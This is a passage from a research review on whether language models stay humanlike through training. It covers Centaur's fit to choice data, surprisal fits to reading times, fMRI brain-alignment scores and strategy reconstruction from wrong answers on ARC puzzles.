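Critics dispute whether these scores show anything about human thinking. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices. For example, someone who has pressed J five times in a row may well press it again, whatever the task. They found that Centaur beat the cognitive models on some tasks even without the task description, and did worse than those models on other tasks when the earlier choices were removed.

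Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had fitted people best. When they deleted everything except the keys that the person had pressed, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on two of the four tasks. When they replaced the instructions with an instruction to always answer J, Centaur didn't follow the new instruction and still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

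The deleted text is better evidence for this than the false order. In the transcripts with the false order, the person plainly isn't following it, so a good predictor of that person should ignore it too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it uses some information about the task. The cognitive models are also a weak comparison, because each used one set of parameters for everybody and could adapt less to a person's habits.

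Binz and colleagues' estimate of the noise ceiling supports part of the criticism. In two experiments, Centaur exceeded the estimated ceiling, which is possible because the standard estimate doesn't account for how a person's earlier choices help predict the next one. When the researchers had Centaur predict each choice separately, its performance dropped to about half the ceiling and roughly matched the cognitive models.

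A broader test suggests a larger role for the task. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed different parts of the transcripts. Replacing what people saw and the feedback they received with generic wording, while keeping their choices, eliminated 75.7% of the learned information and pushed the models' predictions below chance. Earlier choices alone therefore can't account for the models' performance.

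Some of that 75.7% loss may reflect unfamiliar wording rather than missing information. A well-calibrated predictor that loses information should become less certain and do no worse than chance. The models fell below chance, which means they stayed confident while being wrong, perhaps because the generic wording was unlike anything in their training.

Oh and Gobet also found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants in familiar experiments if enough of the smaller model's weights were trainable. On 18 new experiments, larger models did clearly better, and only three of the 14 trained models beat the best base model, which had no training on human choices. A checkpoint's score on experiments like those in its training is therefore weak evidence that it has learned something general about people.

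Other objections concern Centaur's behaviour outside the range of the experiments. In a series of posts, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers (2025) reported that Centaur sometimes repeated lists of 256 digits perfectly, while people typically manage about seven, and that it could respond accurately within a millisecond when told to. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues more generally that the model lacks the most basic limits of the human mind and that its developers did not test it severely enough.

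Centaur predicted people well on ordinary digit lists, but these examples show that a model can have a low NLL without the limit that makes the lists hard for people. If no experiment in the collection goes beyond what people can do, two checkpoints could have the same NLL even though only one has anything like a human memory limit.

When Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Binz and colleagues had not responded to its questions. Their strongest evidence against overfitting is the improvement on new tasks in both studies and a test in which Centaur generated whole sessions by itself. On a two-option gambling task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did. These results don't address the objection about memory limits.

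In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Oh and Gobet accept much the same limitation for their own models but think they could be used to estimate how predictable people are. Such an estimate would help measure drift. If a base model has an NLL of 0.60 on some experiment and its successor has 0.65, the increase of 0.05 is large if the best available predictor reaches 0.55, but minor if it reaches 0.20.

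## Fit to human reading times during and after pretraining

Unlike Psych-201, which records what people chose, reading experiments record how long people spend on each word, either by tracking their eyes or by having them press a key to reveal the next word. People slow down at words they didn't expect. If they slow down at words that a model gave low probability, the model's predictions resemble theirs. The measure needs only word probabilities, so researchers can run it on any checkpoint, including early ones that can't yet answer questions.

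### From surprisal to a score

The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ p(word | all the words before it).

Surprisal is in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and halving a word's probability adds one bit. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) uses the example "I purchased a", which could continue with "banana" or "cassowary". If a model assigns "banana" a probability of 1 in 64 and "cassowary" 1 in 65,536, their surprisals are 6 and 16 bits.

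People would probably read "cassowary" more slowly in any sentence, because it is longer and rarer. To test whether surprisal adds anything, researchers fit two regressions:

1. The baseline regression predicts the time spent on each word from simple properties such as its length and frequency. It usually includes the same properties of the previous word, because difficulty often spills over onto the next word.
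2. The second regression uses the same information plus the model's surprisals.
3. Each regression assigns a probability density f to the time that people actually took. The score is the average gain in its logarithm over N observations:

ΔLL = (1/N) Σ [ln f(time | baseline and surprisal) − ln f(time | baseline)].

Suppose a reader spends 270 milliseconds on "cassowary". The baseline predicts 240 and the second regression 260, and both have an error standard deviation of 50. The gain for this word is (30² − 10²)/(2 × 50²), or 0.16. Some studies, including *Beyond Static and Linear* (2026), calculate the gain on held-out data so that surprisal can't raise the score just by fitting noise.

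The regression fits a weight for surprisal, so doubling every surprisal value leaves the score unchanged. The score depends on how surprising each word is to the model relative to the others, so it is less sensitive to overconfidence than the negative log-likelihood of people's choices.

### Larger models and longer training

In early studies, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. This reversed around 2022, as researchers began to test larger models. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters. It used reading times from 181 people who read short texts, mostly stories, and 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fitted best, and each larger one did worse.

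The larger models fit reading times especially badly on nouns, adjectives and names, which people took longer to read than the regression predicted. Oh and Linzen give the example "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo". A model that has learned this fact assigns "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers don't know where Presley was born.

A follow-up showed that the size effect develops during training. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested checkpoints of eight Pythia models, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order. Most of the models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through pretraining. Size made no systematic difference at that point, but by the end of training, larger models fit worse.

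The models' fit to human reading times fell while they got better at predicting human text. This is possible because the text comes from a huge number of writers, who together know far more than any one reader.

### The tipping point

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, call the peak a tipping point, after which the fit levels off or falls. They doubt that two billion tokens is a special threshold, and instead attribute the tipping point to a "phase transition", a short period early in pretraining when specialised attention heads suddenly emerge.

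An attention head is a component that determines which earlier tokens influence the processing of the current one. Induction heads help a model copy earlier text. If "Marie Curie" has already appeared and "Marie" appears again, an induction head attends to "Curie" and makes it a more likely next word. Syntactic heads connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject.

To separate the two explanations, Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with different amounts of text per update, which changed when the heads emerged. In three of four reading datasets, the peak in fit shifted along with the heads' emergence. The exception was MECO, a multilingual eye-tracking collection with some known errors. The transition came around 64 million tokens in small GPT-2 models and two billion in Pythia.

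They also trained a model with no attention layers, and its fit to reading times didn't fall when the fit of the one-layer and two-layer models began to fall. But a one-layer model can't form induction heads, so the decline can begin without them.

They then looked for a causal link by switching off one head at a time. In one small Pythia model, the more a head behaved like an induction head, the more switching it off tended to improve the fit to the newspaper data (r = 0.7). But they calculated 200 such correlations across models, checkpoints, datasets and types of head, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

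A second experiment tried to stop the heads from forming at all. Aoyama and Wilcox trained two-layer models with an added penalty:

loss = usual prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. After 10 billion tokens, these models tended to fit reading times better than an ordinary model did. On the short stories, the ordinary model's fit fell after the transition, while the penalised models' fit levelled off or kept rising. A similar penalty on copying had mixed effects and made the fit to MECO worse.

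Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards, and that this later learning causes the decline. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the timing. The penalties also made the models worse at grammar or at using earlier context, so the models may have stayed closer to human readers just because they learned less. Even with the penalties, the fit still declined in many cases, but more slowly.

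### Competing explanations

Memorised test passages don't explain why larger models fit human reading times worse. In *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025) trained three models on text that shared no more than 11 consecutive tokens with any test passage, and the larger models still fitted worse on all five datasets. Training the models on the passages themselves then reduced the fit further, especially for larger models. A later checkpoint could therefore seem less humanlike just because its training data included the test passages.

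Oh and Linzen argue that models remember too much. A typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models can also recall the exact words of a text thousands of words later. Several studies found that limiting a model's access to earlier words improved the fit to human reading times. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that training models with a fading memory made the fit worse.

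Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer a different explanation. An n-gram model predicts each word from counts of short word sequences; a bigram model uses only the previous word. Across three model families, surprisals generally correlated best with reading times at the checkpoints that most resembled bigram or trigram models. Michaelov and Levy point out that readers' eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, probably before the brain has fully combined it with the earlier context.

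If they are right, we can infer little from the decline about human expectations in general, because the models would only be moving away from the quick, shallow predictions that guide eye movements. But two quantities that both rise and then fall during training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

In a study of Chinese, *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes and tested 40 checkpoints of each. By the end of training, the largest model's fit to total reading times had fallen from its peak by 85% on encyclopedia-style passages, 24% on news reports and only 3% on a detective novel. Yet its resemblance to a trigram model had fallen by the same amount on the novel as on the news, so losing that resemblance isn't enough to explain the decline in fit.

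Checkpoints showed almost no drift on the novel but a great deal on the encyclopedia passages, so the amount of drift a researcher finds can depend on the choice of text. Genre may explain the difference, since the novel was the only story in the study, but it also differed from the other texts in other ways.

The effect of model size also depends on which layer of the model is used. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and its normal predictions come from the last one. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) also converted the activity of earlier layers into word probabilities. These usually fitted eye-tracking and key-press times better than the final predictions did. With each model's best layer, larger models generally fitted the times as well as smaller ones or better.

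Larger models have more layers to choose from, which favours them in this comparison. But typically about 80% of a large model's inner layers beat the best final-layer score in its family, so the result doesn't depend on a few layers that scored well by chance. There were exceptions, including several languages in which larger models still did worse. A falling score at the output may therefore mean that later layers add knowledge that readers lack, while more humanlike predictions remain inside the model.

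### After instruction tuning

Researchers often cite Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, as evidence that instruction tuning worsens the fit to reading times. Their results for surprisal are more mixed (higher scores are better):

| Models compared | Further training | Newspaper editorials | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Human feedback | 10.33 → 8.97 | 6.41 → 7.07 |
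| LLaMA-2 13B | Human feedback | 9.44 → 9.13 | 5.44 → 5.93 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | Human feedback | 8.21 → 8.67 | 4.51 → 5.60 |
| Falcon 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 9.08 → 11.18 | 7.61 → 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | Supervised fine-tuning | 8.53 → 9.06 | 5.35 → 5.49 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (version 2) | Supervised fine-tuning | 9.93 → 9.35 | 6.45 → 5.30 |
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 (version 3) | Human feedback | 9.93 → 8.91 | 6.45 → 5.83 |

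The fit improved in 8 of the 14 comparisons. Part of the evidence for a decline comes from entropy, which is the average surprisal of the possible next words, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. On two versions of that measure, LLaMA-2's fit worsened in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Kuribayashi and colleagues also compared the tuned models with base models that predicted the passages equally well. Instruction tuning had made most of the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Among base models, worse predictors tend to fit reading times better, so the tuned models' fit should have improved. But in 32 of 34 results, the tuned models fit reading times less well than expected from that trend.

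A small base model predicts text poorly because it has learned less, while a tuned model may do so because tuning has shifted its predictions toward conversation. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, since there is no strong reason to expect both models to fit human reading times equally well.

The researchers suspected that training on human feedback worsened the fit more than supervised fine-tuning did, because Falcon had only supervised fine-tuning and its fit tended to improve. The results in the table give this little support. GPT-3.5's fit got worse after supervised fine-tuning alone, and LLaMA-2's fit improved in four of its six comparisons even though it was trained on human feedback.

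*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) is similarly inconclusive about reading times, since instruction tuning left the fit unchanged or made it worse in half of the models tested. The psycholinguistic losses in Psych-201 don't settle the question because those tasks measure people's responses, not how long they look at each word.

As with Centaur, the effect of further training depends on its objective. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) fine-tuned models to match how much people slow down at misleading sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb. The fine-tuning also improved the models' fit to ordinary reading.

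### Using the measure to detect drift

Because the fit can start falling during pretraining, comparing one base model with its trained successor can be misleading. Suppose the score is 12 early in pretraining, 9 near the end, 8 at the end and 7.5 after reinforcement learning. The drop from 8 to 7.5 may continue the earlier decline, but someone who saw only those two scores could attribute it to reinforcement learning. Scores from several base checkpoints are needed to show the earlier decline. Continuing ordinary pretraining on a copy of the base model would also help show how far the score would have fallen without reinforcement learning.

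The checkpoints also have to start early enough. Aoyama and Wilcox left out the BLOOM models because their released checkpoints probably all come after the phase transition. With such checkpoints, researchers would see only the decline and could mistake the first available score for the peak.

Even a well-measured decline in fit would be only indirect evidence about problem solving. Reinforcement learning could lower the fit by making a model predict equations or a conversation where a newspaper reader expects neither, without changing how the model solves problems. A model could also learn a very unfamiliar way of doing algebra while its predictions for newspaper text stayed the same. Recording how long people spend on each word of a worked solution would bring the measure closer to problem solving, although those people would still be following a solution rather than finding one themselves.

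## Matching brain recordings

A reading experiment yields about one number per word, while a brain scanner records thousands of numbers at once as a person reads the same text. Researchers use these recordings to test whether a model's internal activity resembles human brain activity. Most studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow in small cubes of the brain called voxels.

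### Predicting the brain from the model

López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies, and 22 of them used the same basic method:

1. People read or hear sentences in the scanner, and researchers record how strongly each voxel responds to each sentence.
2. The model processes the same sentences, and researchers save the activity of one of its layers as a list of numbers, x, for each sentence.
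3. On most of the sentences, they fit weights w that turn x into a prediction of the voxel's response y. The usual technique, ridge regression, picks the weights that minimise Σ(y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖².
4. They apply these weights to the remaining sentences and correlate the predicted responses with the recorded ones.
5. They average the correlations over voxels and people, and often divide by the noise ceiling. The result is the model's brain score.

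The λ term penalises large weights. A layer often has several thousand numbers, while one widely used dataset has only 627 sentences, so without the penalty the weights could fit those sentences perfectly and fail on new ones.

The choice of test sentences also affects the score. If sentences from one passage appear in both the fitting and the test data, the weights can rely on the shared topic. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) found that holding out whole topics halved the scores of trained models.

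### Comparing two tables of dissimilarities

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a model with the brain without fitting one to the other. Researchers make a table of how different the brain's responses are for every pair of sentences, usually calculated as 1 minus the correlation between the two response patterns. They make the same kind of table from the model's activity and then correlate the two tables.

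Suppose that there are three sentences, about a dog, a puppy and interest rates:

| Pair | Dissimilarity in the brain | Dissimilarity in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and puppy | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dog and interest rates | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Puppy and interest rates | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The two columns correlate at 0.91, because the brain and the model both treat the dog and puppy sentences as similar. Some researchers correlate the ranks of the values instead, which gives only 0.5 here. (Real studies have far more pairs, such as 196,251 for 627 sentences.)

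### What a match can show about problem solving

A high brain score means that a weighted sum of the model's activity can reproduce differences in the brain's responses. It doesn't show that the model uses this information or works in the same steps as the brain. The weighted sum can also leave out most of a layer's activity. If reinforcement learning gave a model a strange new way of doing algebra, and the sum left out the activity involved, the brain score would stay the same.

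RSA has the opposite weakness because it counts all of the layer's activity. A change unrelated to anything in the brain can lower the similarity even if the humanlike part is intact. Neither method reveals the order of mental steps well, since a scanner often takes only one image every two seconds.

The choice of brain region limits the evidence further. Many studies of language models use the "language network", a set of mostly left-sided regions in the frontal and temporal lobes. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite evidence that this network responds selectively to language and not to arithmetic, and that people with damage confined to language areas can lose language but keep their ability to do mathematics and reason generally. A model could therefore match the language network closely and still solve problems in a way that no person does.

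### Through pretraining

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested 34 checkpoints of eight Pythia models, the same family that Oh and Schuler used for reading times. Brain scores stayed close to those of an untrained network for the first 128 million training tokens, rose sharply to a peak at around 8 billion, and were roughly flat for the rest of the 300 billion. Models of very different sizes followed similar curves.

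The rise in brain scores tracked the models' knowledge of grammar more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving after the scores had levelled off. The researchers therefore say that models "outgrow" the language network. Brain scores didn't fall during pretraining, but fit to reading times did, and in the larger models the two were negatively correlated late in training. Whether a checkpoint looks more humanlike than an earlier one can therefore depend on which measure is used.

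*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports the link with grammar. In OLMo-2 7B and two Pythia models, the gap between how well the model predicted activity in the left and right halves of the brain developed along with its grammar scores, but not with its scores on arithmetic or bracket matching. The link also held in French and Chinese, which OLMo-2 learned later than English.

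Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, looked for a property of the model's activity that might explain the rise. They treated the activity at each token as a point in space and measured the curvature of the path through these points, which is the average angle by which it turns. A straight path has a curvature of 0 degrees, and one that makes a right-angled turn at every token has a curvature of 90 degrees.

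Across 19 checkpoints of Pythia 1B, curvature fell as brain scores rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9 in most language regions. The middle and upper layers had smoother paths than the others and predicted brain activity better. Their advantage appeared early in temporal regions and developed more gradually in frontal ones.

Smoothness and scores both change steadily during training, so Liu and colleagues also controlled for training time. Smoother activity still predicted higher scores in the 1B model, but not reliably in the two smallest models. The brain data came from only five people reading isolated sentences, so we consider smoothness a promising but unconfirmed explanation.

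### A steep fall in vision that may not be real

Image-recognition networks seemed to drift sharply during training. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) trained small networks to recognise objects in images. It used RSA to compare their checkpoints with fMRI recordings from three people's V1, the first part of the cortex to process what we see. With backpropagation, the standard training method, similarity to V1 fell from 0.102 to 0.011 after one pass through the training images. Two methods meant to be closer to biological learning seemed to preserve much more of the match.

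A correction in August 2026 withdrew this comparison of methods because a software fault had produced the biological methods' apparent advantage. The fall under backpropagation remained after the correction, but two other problems with that result then emerged.

The first was image size, because the networks had trained on images 32 pixels wide but the test images were 224 pixels wide. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that with 224-pixel images, similarity fell from 0.053 to 0.012 and then recovered to 0.023. With 32-pixel images, the same network had almost exactly the same similarity at the end of training as at the start. Some of the other learning methods still lost similarity at the smaller size.

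The second problem was how to process the brain data. Each voxel has its own average response, which gives all the response patterns a shared component. If researchers don't subtract this component, the dissimilarities mostly reflect how strongly each image drives V1 overall, which depends on the image's contrast. Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, found that subtracting it cut the untrained network's lead over the trained one from 0.030 to 0.005.

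Across 28 versions of RSA on the same recordings, the untrained network matched the recordings clearly better in 5, the trained network did in 9, and neither did in 14. When ridge regression replaced RSA, the trained network matched better in both datasets tested. These analyses compared only untrained and fully trained networks, so they don't show what happened in between. But reasonable choices of method changed which network matched better, so a brain-score curve from language model checkpoints would also need to be checked under different methods.

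### After instruction tuning

Studies also disagree about whether instruction tuning makes models match the brain better. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* reports that tuning raised brain scores by 6.2% on average. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?*, also found a rise, using RSA. But Gao, Ma and colleagues, in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, found that larger models matched the brain better and that instruction tuning made no difference.

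| | *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* | Ren and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from the model | Activity in the best layer | Average activity in the final layer | Attention between words |
| Method | Linear map | RSA | Linear map |
| People | 5 to 9 per experiment | 5 | 50 in the main experiment |
| Models | 25, mostly T5 and LLaMA, up to 33B | 23, from 7B to 70B | Mainly LLaMA 7B and 13B and tuned versions |
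| Effect of tuning | +6.2% on average | Higher in 13 of 14 tuned models | No significant difference |

The most important difference is probably what the researchers measured in the model. Gao and colleagues used attention, which records how much the model draws on each earlier word when it processes a word. They found that instruction tuning barely changed attention to ordinary sentences in most of the models, so a score based on attention could hardly change either, even if tuning had altered the rest of the model's activity.

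The two studies also differ in the models they used. In the study that found a 6.2% rise, the LLaMA models and one of the larger T5 models gained little or nothing, possibly because they were already close to the noise ceiling. Gao and colleagues' main comparison used LLaMA models, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest.

Ren and colleagues found that LLaMA2's similarity score rose after supervised fine-tuning and human feedback, from 0.221 to 0.241 for the 7B model and from 0.257 to 0.276 for the 70B model. These gains are small, and they are based on five people and 1,000 voxels chosen at random from each person's whole brain. The score for one fine-tuned version of Mistral fell slightly, from 0.253 to 0.248.

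Even a real gain may have little to do with following instructions. In the study that reported the 6.2% figure, the researchers tuned LLaMA-7B themselves, and its brain score rose gradually during tuning. When they removed the instructions from the training examples, the score still rose, but by less. So some of the gain came from training on more text of this kind.

We think the evidence favours a small rise or no change in the match to brain recordings after instruction tuning, with little sign of a fall. Some of the tuned models were also trained on human feedback. None of the comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

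### The same network trained by prediction, correction or reward

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of training directly, on a very small scale. For seven days, 102 adults trained in Brocanto2, an artificial language used in a board game, with a small vocabulary and grammar. On the first day, they lay in a scanner while judging whether sentences were grammatical, and were told after each one whether they were right.

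The researchers then trained copies of a two-layer network on the same language in different ways:

- One learned by prediction, as a base model does.
- One learned by correction. It judged whether sentences were grammatical, and training pushed it towards the right answer.
- One learned by reward. It made the same judgments, and reinforcement learning made rewarded judgments more likely.

The study used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each network with the brain recordings, while controlling for sentence length and for similarity to an untrained network. The prediction-trained network explained the most brain activity, even though the participants had been learning from feedback. The correction-trained network matched some language regions. The reward-trained network judged about 96% of sentences correctly, averaged over ten training runs, but showed no significant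 match anywhere in the brain.

This is the clearest demonstration that a network trained by reward can do a task well without detectably resembling the brains of people doing the same task. It is weaker evidence that reward produces less resemblance than correction does. The correction-trained network reached 100% accuracy, but the brain regions it matched varied greatly between training runs. The resulting brain maps had an average correlation of only about 0.12, compared with about 0.86 for the prediction-trained network. With only two possible judgments, a reward also identifies the right answer, so the reward-trained and correction-trained networks received much the same information and differed mainly in how training used it.

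The result may not apply to large language models, mainly because the reward-trained network started from random weights. A language model has already learned from trillions of tokens of text when reinforcement learning begins, so the reward modifies internal activity that prediction has shaped. A closer test would be to train the small network by prediction first and then by reward, and measure whether its match to the brain recordings disappears.

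The task was also much narrower than those in post-training. A network needs to keep only enough information to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, while a reasoning model has to write long solutions in readable language. The people and the network were also at different stages of learning, because the brain recordings came from beginners on their first day. Even on the seventh day, people's accuracy peaked at 79%, well below the network's. A comparison with fluent speakers might have come out differently.

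### How much of the match comes from training

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained language models had about half the brain score of trained ones, even on new topics, which suggests that brain scores reflect more than what a model has learned. Much of the untrained models' score came from combining information across words. Averaging the random codes for all the words in a sentence worked better than using only the last word.

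Another problem is that larger models give the linear map more features to work with. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study that compared trained models with untrained ones of the same shape and size, and found that the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. This is less of a concern for measuring drift, because checkpoints of a single model all have the same number of features.

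Simple properties of the stimuli can also predict brain recordings surprisingly well. In the vision studies, each image's brightness and local contrast alone predicted V1 responses better than any network did. A network's score therefore means little without comparing it to a simple baseline.

Some methods fail even more basic checks. When AlKhamissi and colleagues gave a model random tokens in place of the sentences that people had read, centered kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity, scored about the same, while linear prediction dropped clearly. The noise ceiling can also be too high. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) warns that when people see images in the same order, responses recorded in the same scanning run share patterns unrelated to the images, which makes people look more alike than they are and raises the ceiling.

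However, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) provides some evidence that the match is not just an artefact. Merlin and Toneva trained models so that brain activity was hard to predict from the models' internal activity, while preserving their ability to predict text. Control models had the same training, but with the brain images in shuffled order. On more than 200 language tests, the models that had lost their match to the brain generally did worse than the controls, especially on grammar and meaning.

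This suggests that the information that predicts brain activity is also useful for language. The models may still process language differently from people, because any system that handles grammar well may need some of the same information. The results were also inconsistent for GPT-2, where the training removed less of the match. The tests measured linguistic knowledge, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could lose its match to brain recordings and still be good at mathematics.

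### As similar as another brain

A score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. A model passes the "NeuroAI Turing Test", proposed in 2025, if its activity resembles a person's brain activity as closely as another person's does.

*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to 47 vision models, using recordings from ten people who watched short videos. With linear prediction, the best models matched or beat other people's brains in almost every visual region. Models with quite different designs and training scored practically the same. With RSA, the models showed no similar sign of having reached the limit.

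Passing the test with linear prediction is weaker evidence that a model is humanlike than it seems. As with survey answers, a model can predict a person's data better than other people's data do just because those data are noisy. Linear prediction also fits weights to the model's features, which can give more weight to whichever features are useful.

Höfling and colleagues propose that a model layer should also reproduce a brain region's pattern of similarities to other regions. Suppose activity in one person's V1 has a similarity of 0.6 to another person's V1, 0.5 to a neighbouring visual area and 0.1 to an area that responds to faces. A model layer that scores 0.6 on all three would match V1 as well as another brain does but fail to reproduce V1's pattern of similarities. These patterns were very stable between people, yet even the highest-scoring models often failed to reproduce them.

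This stricter test would also be useful for language models. If two checkpoints had the same brain score but only the earlier one reproduced the human pattern across regions, the test would show that the later one had drifted, which the ordinary score can't detect.

### Recordings made while people solve problems

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who were reading, listening or watching. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest extending the comparisons to other brain systems, including the "multiple demand" network, which is active during many kinds of difficult tasks. Gao and colleagues point out that no brain data is openly available from people doing the sort of tasks that instruction tuning trains models to do.

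They did have recordings of people answering multiple-choice questions about a Chinese audiobook. Instruction tuning slightly lowered the fit of LLaMA3 8B, from 0.219 to 0.211, but raised the fit of the 70B model from 0.243 to 0.259. The two models changed in opposite directions, so there is no clear effect to explain.

In *Brain Alignment of Reasoning and Action Representations from Vision-Language and Action Models*, Oota, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) came closer to studying problem solving by using brain recordings of 32 people playing Atari-style video games. They gave frames from the games to vision-language models, which process images and text, and to action models, which have further training in operating software and games. Without a text prompt, the vision-language model's activity predicted brain activity with an average correlation of 0.029, compared with 0.005 for a game-playing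 program trained by reinforcement learning.

This does not show that reinforcement learning makes a system less brainlike. The researchers represented the game-playing program only by how often it chose each action, not by its internal activity. All the correlations are also tiny, partly because they are averages over the whole cortex, much of which may have little to do with the game.

Oota and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5, a reasoning model. Its activity tended to match the players' brain activity less well while it wrote out its reasoning than while it named an action. Its reasoning may have been unlike the players' thinking, but the players were also pressing buttons throughout, which gave activity related to choosing an action an obvious advantage in this comparison.

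The vision-language and action models predicted brain activity about equally well overall. The researchers also compared each model's activity when a prompt focused on choosing an action with its activity when a prompt focused on reasoning, and measured what each contributed to the predictions beyond the other. For the vision-language models, the two prompts contributed similar amounts, 12.4% for action and 9.5% for reasoning. For the action models, the action prompt contributed 25.6%, while adding the reasoning prompt made predictions slightly worse.

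The two groups differ in more than their final training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. But two models can have the same brain score for different reasons, and a model's score could stay flat across checkpoints while its approach to a task changes substantially.

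## Sorting solutions by the strategy behind them

A brain score gives little information about which steps a solver took. Researchers can learn more from the pattern of the solver's answers, or from the working the solver writes down or speaks aloud.

Suppose two children subtract 47 from 62 and both get 25 instead of 15. Ann took the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Ben borrowed a ten for the units but forgot to take it off the tens. Comparing their accuracy or their answers on this problem would not reveal the difference in method. A second problem could, because on 84 − 58 Ann gets 34 and Ben gets 36 (the correct answer is 26). Their written work would reveal it on the first problem, because only Ben writes a borrowed 1.

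### Reconstructing a rule from a wrong answer

LeGris and colleagues inferred methods from answers in their study of the ARC grid puzzles. For each wrong grid that a person or model had produced, they searched for a short computer program that would produce the same grid:

1. They started with a reference program that solves the puzzle, in a small programming language with 160 built-in functions for operations such as rotating a grid. People had written these programs for 400 puzzles, and Gemini wrote them for 361 others.
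2. They removed wrong grids that reveal no rule, such as blank grids and copies of the input.
3. They showed Gemini the puzzle, the reference program and one wrong grid, and asked for edits that would make the program produce that grid. They collected 15 sets of edits per grid, five each with a limit of two, four and eight lines.
4. They ran every edited program and kept those that reproduced the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in grids of ten or more.
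5. Gemini compared each surviving program with the reference program and assigned the mistake to one of seven categories, or marked it unclassifiable.

In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most common wrong answer had a different shape in red, and a program that colours the rightmost shape red reproduces it. When LeGris and colleagues ran this program on the puzzle's three examples, it got the first two right, because the least common shape happened to be on the right in both, but it failed on the third. People who gave this answer may have found a rule that fit most of the examples and stopped there. This mistake falls under "attribute misselection", which means basing a choice on the wrong feature.

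### What the reconstructed rules have in common

The method reproduced 49% of people's wrong attempts and between 51% and 63% of the models'. A simpler search that tried all 16.7 million single-line edits reproduced 26% of people's attempts on the 400 easier puzzles, about half as many as the full method. Eight lines of edits can produce many different grids, though, so some matches may be coincidences. Running the full method on made-up wrong grids would show how many.

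The rules behind the mistakes tended to be too simple. On the easier puzzles, programs that reproduced people's mistakes were 19% shorter than the reference programs. Some of this comes from the procedure, because edits could replace lines but not add them. To measure this effect, LeGris and colleagues repeated the search with the correct grid as the target, and those programs were only 5% shorter. Models oversimplified too, and the less accurate ones did so more. The programs that reproduced their mistakes were shorter than programs for correct grids, by amounts ranging from 12% for Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model, to 29% for GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort. Because edits could not add lines, the method will also tend to miss solvers who made a rule too complicated.

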